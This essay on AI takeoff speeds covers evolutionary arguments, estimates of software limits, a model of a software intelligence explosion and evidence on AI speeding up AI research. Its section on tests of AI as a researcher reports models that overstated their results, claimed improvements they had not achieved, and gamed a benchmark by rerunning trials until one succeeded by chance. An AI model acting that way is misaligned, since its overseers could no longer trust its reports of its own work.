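This is a good reply if engineers build minds in the order that evolution did, but so far they haven't. Language came early in AI, though it came last in evolution, and models wrote fluent essays while robots still moved far less well than a squirrel. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this. If the two halves took equally long, he would conclude that engineers had found a way to match *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, and that their method didn't extend to what *Homo sapiens* can do. Language models don't match *Homo erectus* either, but they show that a machine can acquire some of the most recent human abilities without most of the older ones. So it is hard to say when AI was at "ape level", or whether it ever was.

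### Did selection bring accelerating returns?

Yudkowsky first made the case from human evolution at length in 2008, in a debate with Hanson later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In his contribution *Surprised by Brains*, two observers who have never seen intelligence discuss the newly evolved hominids. The Skeptic points out that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without building anything as complex as a cell. The Skeptic also argues that chimpanzees should be 95% as good as hominids at trading ideas, because they share 95% of their genome. This reasoning is sensible, but its conclusion is wrong. The dialogue shows that extrapolating from the past can miss an enormous change, but it can't show that another such change is likely.

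Hanson mainly objected to the idea that one project could pull far ahead of the others. In the debate, he cites Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to build still better ones, but his team never became radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concludes that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community. Information also leaks between competitors. A comment on *Surprised by Brains* argues that a useful change in the human brain could not spread to chimpanzees, because the two species don't interbreed, whereas people copy each other's inventions. AI developers copy each other too, so a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees is less likely to open between two companies, though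 copying doesn't prevent all of them from improving quickly together.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky frames the evolutionary case in terms of returns, the extra ability that each additional unit of selection brings. If returns had been falling steeply, later gains should have taken much longer than earlier ones, but the fossils show no such slowdown. By Yudkowsky's figures, the step from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took 1.8 million. These species are arbitrary markers, but brain size also seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate over the whole period.

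A second piece of evidence is the brain's energy use, which in humans is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less tissue, and extra thinking were of little use, the brain should shrink and the animal should use the energy for something else. Hominid brains instead grew fourfold. Improvements in how the brain worked must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient light bulbs can lead people to use so much more light that they spend more on it.

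Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably became stronger as our ancestors came to depend on them. This complicates the argument, since stronger selection could speed up progress even if each unit of selection achieved no more than before. But stronger selection can explain only so much, because some changes have to wait for others. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more offspring takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. Our line has had roughly 300,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees, if each lasted 20 years. That is enough time for only about 340 such changes if each depends on the one before, though many independent changes can spread at the same time. This limit would explain why a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain rather than a new organ.

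The returns can't have fallen very far, because a mutation with a tiny advantage usually disappears before it can spread. Sexual selection is an exception, since a slight mental advantage can bring a large reproductive one if everyone wants the cleverest available mate. Sexual selection aside, the evidence is fairly good that returns did not diminish sharply on the way to humans. It doesn't establish that they increased, and Yudkowsky says the likely rise in selection pressure prevents a strong conclusion. Steady returns do not imply a sudden jump, but they are enough to rule out some pessimistic models of AI progress, such as those in which each small gain in ability needs exponentially more hardware.

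### Christiano: evolution was not trying to make scientists

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) explains the jump from apes to humans by a change in what selection favoured. Chimpanzees evolved under little pressure to make technology, do science or build up a culture. A few simple changes might therefore have made them much better at all three, but selection had not favoured those changes. Once our ancestors' way of life began to reward these abilities, the abilities improved quickly from a very low base. Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes this argument at length.

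Natural selection does not optimise for taking over the world. It can't anticipate which skills will matter to an animal's distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains a great deal. Christiano expects steady change only in whatever a process is optimising, and points out that other features of a technology often change abruptly. People who build AI will be optimising its usefulness throughout, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

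If this is right, a chimpanzee is a poor guide to what an AI somewhat below human level could do. Chimpanzees can't do office work, but they didn't evolve under selection for it. Developers would find uses for AI well before it could match a person. AI would then affect the economy early, and human-level AI would arrive in a world that weaker systems had already changed.

Christiano's view is called gradualist only by comparison with Yudkowsky's. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. He puts the chance of a faster takeoff at about one in three. The same blog's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares gradual takeoff to the side of Mount Everest, which would be terrifying to ski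 down even though no point is much higher than the points a millimetre away.

Yudkowsky and Christiano can agree that selection on intelligence became stronger. They disagree about whether engineers who aim at intelligence from the start will still find small changes with enormous effects.

### Ngo: engineers can overlook things too

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo gives the first a 50% probability and the second 30%, and describes both as very hard to pin down.

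There are three explanations for why other animals lack anything like human culture, in Ngo's account:

- Culture may be of little use to animals whose memory, reasoning and social skills are weaker than ours (40%).
- It may be useful, but selection may not have favoured it directly (45%).
- It may have been too complex for them to evolve (15%).

Only the second fits Christiano's argument well, but it has its own difficulty. Chimpanzees did evolve some altruistic behaviour, and the beginnings of culture could have spread among relatives in the same way.

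The first explanation allows a sudden jump even when the underlying skills improve steadily. Suppose that each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and that one failure ends the chain. The expected number of attempts up to and including the failure is

1 / (1 − p)

At 90% accuracy the chain lasts for ten attempts, at 95% for twenty and at 99% for a hundred. The skills of a species whose memory improves gradually could therefore suddenly start to last long enough for later generations to build on them. An AI system that carries out long tasks has a similar problem if one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. Gradually reducing its error rate could greatly lengthen the tasks it can finish, although developers would see the error rate falling and might anticipate the effect.

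Ngo also doubts that researchers are so good at noticing what evolution missed. The field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Someone who had never seen a cultural species might not have predicted that chimpanzees had so much to gain from culture. If researchers find an important idea late, when they already have far more computing power than it needs, the resulting jump could be larger than if they had found it earlier. Researchers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it directly. They would then have to reward tasks that are easy to measure and hope that more general abilities develop, which would put them in a position close to evolution's.

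A comment on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replies that simple changes to chimpanzees must have existed, or humans would not have evolved. On this view, the only question is whether we should expect people to miss the equivalent changes in AI. The success of language models supports both sides. Developers trained them to predict text, and abilities such as arithmetic developed without anyone aiming at them, as Ngo's argument would suggest. But thousands of researchers then tested what the models could do and worked on whatever seemed useful, which natural selection cannot do. Writing the post moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

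### What culture changed

The size of the jump from apes to humans depends on what one measures. Brain size grew by a factor of four, while technology went from cracking nuts with a stone to landing on the Moon. People with brains like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time an observer would have seen a moderately successful ape with good tools. Almost everything that makes humans look so far ahead of chimpanzees came later, when brains were no longer growing.

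Yudkowsky takes seriously the objection that individual humans may not be enormously cleverer than chimpanzees, and that most of the difference comes from large numbers of people sharing knowledge. If being able to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that can be crossed only once, AI can't gain as much from it as humans did. Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only just past the threshold. People communicate slowly and can't copy a skill from one brain to another, whereas AI systems could. The printing press also brought large gains long after speech and writing, which is hard to reconcile with a single threshold.

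Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, makes culture the whole explanation in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). "Sharp left turn" is a name for the idea that AI's abilities will suddenly grow and spread to many new areas. In most species, Pope argues, each animal learns throughout its life and loses everything when it dies. Only genetic changes remain, and they are tiny. Pope assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

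2 per second × 6×10^8 seconds ≈ 1.2×10^9 adjustments per generation

If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of this, and each adjustment is worth as much as a generation of selection, then culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The jump came from ending an enormous waste and didn't require a sudden improvement in the brain.

According to Pope, AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Evolution in effect ran a billion steps of learning, deleted the result, took one small step and started again. AI developers put much of their computation into one large model and keep what it learns. They do train new models from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would help only moderately. Pope doubted that all the experiments behind GPT-4 had used as much computation as its final training run. Pope may have underestimated the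 experiments, because final runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. Even so, recovering all the computation used in experiments would yield about a factor of ten, compared with the factor of a billion in Pope's account of evolution.

The figure of 100,000 is very rough. Every child learns to walk and to recognise faces, so most of what a brain learns would add nothing to what other brains already know. And nobody has shown that one adjustment in a brain achieves as much as a generation of selection.

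Critics also dispute the history. Many animals pass on information without genes, for example when their young imitate them. In monkeys, about a tenth of the neurons in some brain areas respond both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another do the same, which may help it to imitate. If passing on learned skills was so valuable and animals could already do it, it is strange that no species before humans did it more. Perhaps the decisive change was something else, such as fire, which made food easier to digest, or better cooperation, or the first ideas that people copied faster than they forgot. Once ideas could spread and compete, culture became a second evolutionary process, much faster than genetic evolution. A similar new process might appear suddenly in AI.

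People can pass on far more through speech than through imitation, because they can explain why a method works. Young children also do much better than chimpanzees in tests of learning from others, while the two do about equally well in some tests of memory and physical understanding. So culture probably explains a large part of the jump from apes to humans. But Pope goes further and concludes that we can learn nothing from evolution about the speed of AI progress. To justify that, we would need to know the mechanism well enough to be sure that AI lacks it.

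AI has at least one similar form of waste. Copies of a deployed model work on millions of problems but retain nothing unless the developer uses the records for later training. The copies use much less than a billion times the computation that goes into training, since OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 to serve customers. Even so, a model that learned from all its copies' experience would have a source of knowledge that no person has.

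Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff. It could still happen if AI speeds up AI research or collects its own training data, but those processes would have to be studied directly.

### How much one case can show

Only one species has gone from ape-level to human-level intelligence, and we can't rerun the process under different conditions to see which ones mattered. We also can't tell from the surviving evidence when selection for intelligence became stronger, or how much of our ancestors' success came from individual intelligence. Ngo looks for other evolutionary jumps and suggests the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most of the major animal groups appeared, but neither was a jump in intelligence. The selection effects discussed earlier are less of a problem here, because they allow at most one hard step since the split from chimpanzees.

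Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2) before considering human evolution. If the human record is twice as likely in a world where intelligence tends to improve in jumps as in one where it doesn't, the odds become even. But Christiano and Pope both explain the record without any such tendency. The more plausible their explanations are, the closer the ratio of those two likelihoods gets to one. At a ratio of 1.2, the chance of a fast takeoff rises only to 37.5%.

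It is also hard to decide what counts as a jump, because the answer depends on what is measured. LEDs appeared around 1960 and became much more efficient in the 1990s. A graph of LED efficiency alone shows a sudden rise, but a graph of the most efficient lighting available at each date is much smoother, because other lamps were already efficient. Similarly, the step from apes to humans can accurately be described as an extension of the ape brain or as a sharp break in technology.

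### AI's passage through the human range

The record of AI progress is now better evidence than the ape analogy. Yudkowsky observed in 2013 that people judge intelligence on a scale from the village idiot to Einstein, which covers only a small part of the range from a bacterium to a human. An AI that improves steadily on the wider scale would seem stuck below the village idiot for decades, then pass Einstein soon after reaching the village idiot's level.

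This was a good prediction about timing. AI research began in the 1950s and took more than sixty years to produce a model that could write a few coherent pages, GPT-3, in 2020. Only six years later, AI systems were proving new mathematical results.

The step from apes to humans looks much longer when measured in computation. Training Grok 4 in 2025 took about 25 times as much computation as training GPT-4 in 2023. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute grew by a factor of more than 200 in those two years, over ten times the 16-fold increase suggested by the difference between chimpanzee and human brains. AI still could not match people at everything after that increase, so developers did not get the equivalent of the step from chimpanzee to human from one small addition.

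AI also did not reach human level all at once. Programs overtook the best players at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, but even current models show little sign of learning from practice. Weaker systems were useful long before they could replace anyone, as Christiano expected. On most measures, progress from 2023 to 2026 was continuous and very fast. This is closer to Christiano's view than to a sudden jump, though Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would pass through the range of human ability quickly has also held up well.

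The record so far covers little of takeoff itself. World output has not begun to double every four years, so Christiano's test is still undecided. Developers also still lack a method that lets a model learn a job from a few months of experience, as a person does. They know this and are looking for one, whereas evolution did not aim for culture before it appeared. If the method is simple, developers could add it to models that already know far more than any one person, and AI could then improve much more abruptly than it did between 2023 and 2026.

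## How much room is left, and whether AI can search it quickly

Human brains can learn a job in a few months, so we know that a method for doing this exists. There may be much better ones. Natural selection works without foresight, could build brains only from living cells, and often produces clumsy designs. In giraffes, for example, one nerve runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it started. If the brain's way of learning is similarly roundabout, engineers can probably improve on it.

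*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a self-described rough research note, uses this reasoning to estimate that AI software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude of effective compute.

### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The estimate starts from a hypothetical future model that takes 10^29 FLOP to train, about 200 times as much as Grok 4. A person learns with about 10^24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor. If each FLOP is as useful in the model as in the brain, the model uses 10^5 times as much computation as a person to learn the same things, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues then add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for ways of learning better than people do, which gives a total of 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

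The five orders of magnitude that separate the model from a person are better supported than the 4 to 12 beyond human efficiency. People become capable adults on 10^24 FLOP, so we know that learning this efficiently is possible. The size of the gap depends on the starting model. If developers reached the same ability with 10^27 FLOP, the gap would be only three orders of magnitude. Nobody has seen a learner that is 10,000 times as efficient as a human, let alone a trillion times.

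Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, list where these further gains might come from.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| More training data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 |
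| Combining the genetic advantages of different people | 3 to 10 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 |

These multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

Very little of this comes from evolution being a blind search. The giraffe's nerve is the example given for better learning algorithms, which contribute a factor of only 3 to 30. The physical constraints are mostly limits of living tissue. For instance, a synapse can respond only to what happens near it, while backpropagation adjusts every parameter in a network according to the final error.

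The largest item is also the most doubtful. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but only about 10^9 seconds of experience to set them. A rule of thumb for training language models is to use around 20 data points per parameter. If it applied to brains, a smaller network trained on more data could match a person while using 10,000 to 100,000 times less computation. Taken literally, the rule implies a network with fewer than a billion parameters and roughly ten times as much experience as a person gets. Such a small network seems unlikely to do everything a brain does, and Davidson and Houlden accept that brains may follow a completely different rule.

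Hardware could add to the gains from software. Davidson and colleagues think chips could become about 200 times as energy-efficient with current technology, and about a million times if they approached the Landauer limit. The second estimate assumes ten bit erasures per FLOP, whereas Erdil allowed 100 to 1,000. Production could grow 300,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. Together, the hardware and software gains come to about 24 orders of magnitude, but the hardware gains would probably arrive more slowly because they require new factories and power stations.

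### The price of finding it

All these estimates concern how good the finished software could be. The 10^24 FLOP in the calculation is the compute a brain uses to learn, given a design that evolution had already worked out. Finding that design took an estimated 10^41 FLOP. If a developer's model is 10^5 times less efficient than a brain, the calculation gives five orders of magnitude of room for improvement, whether closing the gap would take one good idea or a century of research.

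We know from stars that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but fusion reactors are still hard to design. Similarly, being far from the limits means that progress doesn't have to stop soon, but we can't infer from this how fast it will be.

Evolution's search gives at most a loose upper bound on the computation needed to find a learner as good as a person, and no bound for a better learner, because evolution never found one. Forecasters therefore estimate how much effort further improvement would take by comparing past growth in AI research effort with the improvement that followed.

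### Why a higher requirement need not mean a slower takeoff

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model was an early attempt to do this. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes it, the model splits research on AI software and hardware into many tasks. It takes the training requirement for advanced AI from Cotra's method and makes a separate assumption about how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over more tasks, research speeds up and effective compute grows faster.

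Raising the requirement delays takeoff but doesn't change the gap between doing 20% of the tasks and doing all of them, so it can affect the length of takeoff only indirectly. Two plausible indirect effects push in opposite directions.

A higher compute requirement means takeoff starts later, when budgets may have stopped growing quickly. A thousandfold gap takes three years to cross if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but more than six if it grows threefold. But a developer with enough chips for a larger training run can also run more copies of the resulting system. Performing 10^29 FLOP in about four months takes 10^22 FLOP/s, enough to run ten million copies if each uses 10^15 FLOP/s, as the brain does. Performing 10^32 FLOP in the same time takes enough chips to run ten billion copies, more than the number of people alive. If those copies can do research, takeoff could be late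 and very fast. This applies only if developers meet the requirement with more chips, because better software would not give them a larger computer.

So even if the evolution anchor were right about the requirement, it would not follow that takeoff will be slow.

### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that this is plausible once AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden built on that work to estimate how fast and how far the software would improve.

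Their starting point is an AI system that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed. Let S be the level of software, defined so that doubling S is as useful as running twice as many copies. L is the research labour that the copies provide, which is proportional to S, and C is the computation available for experiments. Leaving out some constants, software then improves at the rate

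dS/dt = a × [L^α × C^(1−α)]^λ × S^(1−β)

Here a is a constant, and α is the importance of labour relative to experiments. λ is less than 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better.

Because L rises with S and C is fixed, the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(αλ − β). Better software speeds up research by adding labour, which is the αλ in the exponent, and slows it down by using up the easier ideas, which is the β. The ratio of the two is the returns parameter:

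r = αλ / β

r is measured as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the harder problems, and each doubling of software takes less time than the last. Progress slows down if r is below 1.

Davidson and Houlden's median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β. This makes αλ equal to 0.3 and r equal to 1.2. The time for each doubling, as a multiple of the one before, is

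2^(β − αλ) = 2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966

Each doubling therefore takes 3.4% less time than the last. The table shows how other values of r would change the pace, with αλ held at 0.3 and no limit on how good software can get.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Pace after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37% longer | 1/23 of the initial pace |
| 1 | the same | unchanged |
| 1.2 | 3.4% shorter | 1.4 times the initial pace |
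| 3.6 | 14% shorter | 4.5 times the initial pace |

### One year at the median

Davidson and Houlden think software, measured this way, has recently doubled every three months. In their median case, full automation makes software improve eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r stayed at 1.2, the doubling times would keep shrinking and add up to only 11 months, after which software would be infinitely good.

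To prevent this, the model includes a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden assume that their automated researcher takes 10^28 FLOP to train, which makes it 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. Adding the 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond human learning puts the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, about tenfold a year, that is 6 to 16 years of progress. The parameter r falls steadily to zero at the ceiling, so from a starting value of 1.2 it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there.

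With every input at its median, software's doubling time falls from 11 days to just under 10 within three months, then lengthens to more than a month by the end of the year. Software doubles about 26 times in that year. At the recent rate of four doublings a year, that would take 6.5 years. Davidson and Houlden assume that chips have been responsible for half of recent AI progress, so the 26 doublings equal a little over three years of overall AI progress.

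If software had kept improving at a steady eight times the old rate, it would have doubled 32 times. So in the median case, nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump, and the acceleration that the word "explosion" refers to is brief and slight.

Other inputs give much faster progress. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from wide ranges, including 0.4 to 3.6 for r and 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up. They find about a 60% chance that the explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

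The initial jump is smaller than the increase in labour. Thirty copies at thirty times the speed do 900 times as much thinking, but they share the same chips for experiments. In the formula, 30 times as many researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total of 15. In a survey, five AI researchers gave estimates that imply a factor of 10 when they were asked directly and 28 when they were asked about each source of speed separately. Davidson and Houlden chose 8 to be cautious, since weaker AI systems may already have found the easier improvements.

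### How solid is r?

The estimate of r starts from Epoch AI's data on image-recognition programs and goes through five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main stage of training | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
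| Researchers can no longer move to larger computers, where new methods start to work | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Several of these adjustments are guesses, and the resulting r is very close to 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowing down. A slightly larger reduction at any of the last three steps would put it below 1. The last step also depends on the distance to the limits, which Davidson and Houlden call a massive remaining uncertainty. The comparison with human learning therefore determines both the estimated ceiling and how quickly r falls towards zero.

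The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the same feedback differently. Its model first estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, then tracks improvements in AI's research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from their results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, whereas faster coding helps less and less once chips are the limit. In the fastest simulated takeoffs, AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, even with no extra chips. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, gave a 30% chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three.

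The project has since changed how it dates the first stage. It used to extrapolate the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, although nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation. The August 2026 version can instead use company revenue or, preferably, how much AI speeds up software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

### Experiments need chips

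The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computation. If every improvement needs a fixed amount of experimenting, a thousand times as many researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing time.

The formula allows labour to make up for scarce computation, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running them on a smaller scale. Interviews with AI researchers for *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast from the AI Futures Project, give this some support. The researchers thought they would progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computation. But full automation would leave each unit of labour with 1/900 of the computation it had before, and no one has experience of research under those conditions.

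Developers' computing power won't stay fixed either. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. That growth would add to progress during an explosion, but if the explosion lasted only a few months, most of it would be over before new chips could make much difference.

A related problem is that the benefits of some methods appear only at larger scales. Forethought suggests that algorithms might improve half as fast if training runs stopped growing, which would halve r and could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Halving Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 would partly double-count this effect, because they had already reduced r from 3 to 1.7 for nearly the same reason. But that reduction may be too small if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains depended on scale.

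Computation will probably limit the search for something that learns like a person even more tightly. Researchers can test a faster way to multiply matrices in moments, but to learn whether a new method lets a model keep learning a profession for years, they have to give the model a great deal of experience, even if they can run it faster than real time. Cotra's long-horizon requirement was so large for the same reason.

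### Ideas get harder to find

Another objection is that research in mature fields needs more and more effort for the same rate of progress. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This shows that β is above zero, which the model already assumes, but r could still be above 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the same four decades. By this crude measure r was about 5, so if chips had been able to design better chips at that rate, progress would have accelerated.

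Chips are an unusually favourable case, though. Davidson and Houlden note that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, and they lower r because they assume software will come to resemble those fields. They assume a smooth decline, but good ideas for improving software could also run out abruptly, long before software reaches any physical limit.

### Data for a subject nobody has written about

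Models learned today's AI research from millions of articles, tutorials and programs that people wrote. No such material will exist for important new methods that AI invents, so a model that needs many examples may be worse at using its own inventions than at using the Transformer. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI systems could deal with it by writing large amounts of practice material or by finding a way to learn from fewer examples.

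Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the slowdown makes each stage 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second still takes only six weeks. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion more than twice as long.

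The argument depends on the tax staying about the same at each stage, but it could grow if later methods have less and less in common with anything in the human record. A more basic problem, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that good judgement at the edge of a fast-moving field may itself require learning from a few examples, as people do. AI might then need the better learning method before it could carry out the explosion that is supposed to produce that method.

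Forethought answers that AI can match people at research overall while remaining worse at this, by running many more copies, working faster and checking constantly. People could also keep doing the tasks for which data are scarce. It is uncertain whether this combination could find a new learning method, and Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

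If AI found a better learning method, applying it elsewhere might be comparatively easy. Unlike natural selection, developers could deliberately test a new method on unfamiliar software and games before trying it on a real job. A thousand people recording their work for four months would then provide over 300 years of experience in that job.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that gives some idea of how well AI can search for new methods on its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, which people had recently published. SDPO has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

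Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. It seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed it had. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all such work carefully, which makes it less useful.

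Newer models had probably learned about SDPO during training. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method, but fell short of the original result. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Even models that probably knew the idea therefore had trouble implementing it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems. Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and we don't know how many other human attempts failed. The same kind of selection effect makes our own evolution poor evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. A good human researcher with one attempt and 3,000 hours of chip time might also have failed. The test shows that these models can't reliably invent a technique of this quality, but we can't tell from it how much worse than people they are.

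In July 2026, as part of a Princeton evaluation project called CRUX, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research projects and asked the original researchers to judge the resulting papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) discusses this method under the name "shadow evaluations". The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. A repeat with a different model and different supporting software produced the same kinds of failure.

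AI does much better when the goal is precise. In one test, models had to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy on a single chip in as little time as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the existing record. "Specification gaming" is another name for reward hacking. A program can time a training run automatically, which is easier than deciding whether a research question is worth pursuing.

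### Faster progress at Anthropic

These tests measure AI working alone, but so far AI has mostly worked alongside researchers. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

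The public evidence for this is thin. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

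If the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Progress comes from both chips and software, and the growth in chips did not speed up. If the two had been contributing equally, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Experiments also need computation, so if labour and computation matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes about nine times as much effective labour. Cotra suggests a factor of about ten, to allow for easy ideas being used up sooner, which is roughly in line with the 12 that Anthropic's staff informally report. A factor of ten is equivalent to every researcher thinking and typing ten times as fast, which is worth more than hiring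 ten times as many people.

A tenfold gain is compatible with the failures in Epoch AI's test, because people can choose the questions and catch the mistakes while AI does most of the work in between. This can greatly speed up research, but it doesn't show that AI could do the research without people.

### What the speed-up implies for takeoff

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. That acceleration depends on a feedback loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour produces more useful research, and the research makes AI more capable. Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than expected.

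The evidence about the other two links is weaker. A doubling of progress without faster growth in chips counts against the view that computation strictly limits research. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing, so its experience doesn't show what happens when the supply is fixed, and shortages could become severe later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Davidson takes this as some evidence against the concern that methods will need ever larger training runs, but still thinks an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without one, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

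The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speed-up by November 2026. When they keep only the simulations that match it, the median date for an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete is February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste linearly gives July or September 2027, and other simple methods give dates up to mid-2028. The forecasters all now expect such an AI in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

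The model gave such a low probability to what happened that new inputs alone won't fix it, and Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on an explanation for the error. The forecast also depends heavily on one uncertain measurement, because they kept only the few simulations that fit it. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is nearer 1.3, the earlier forecasts were less wrong than they seem.

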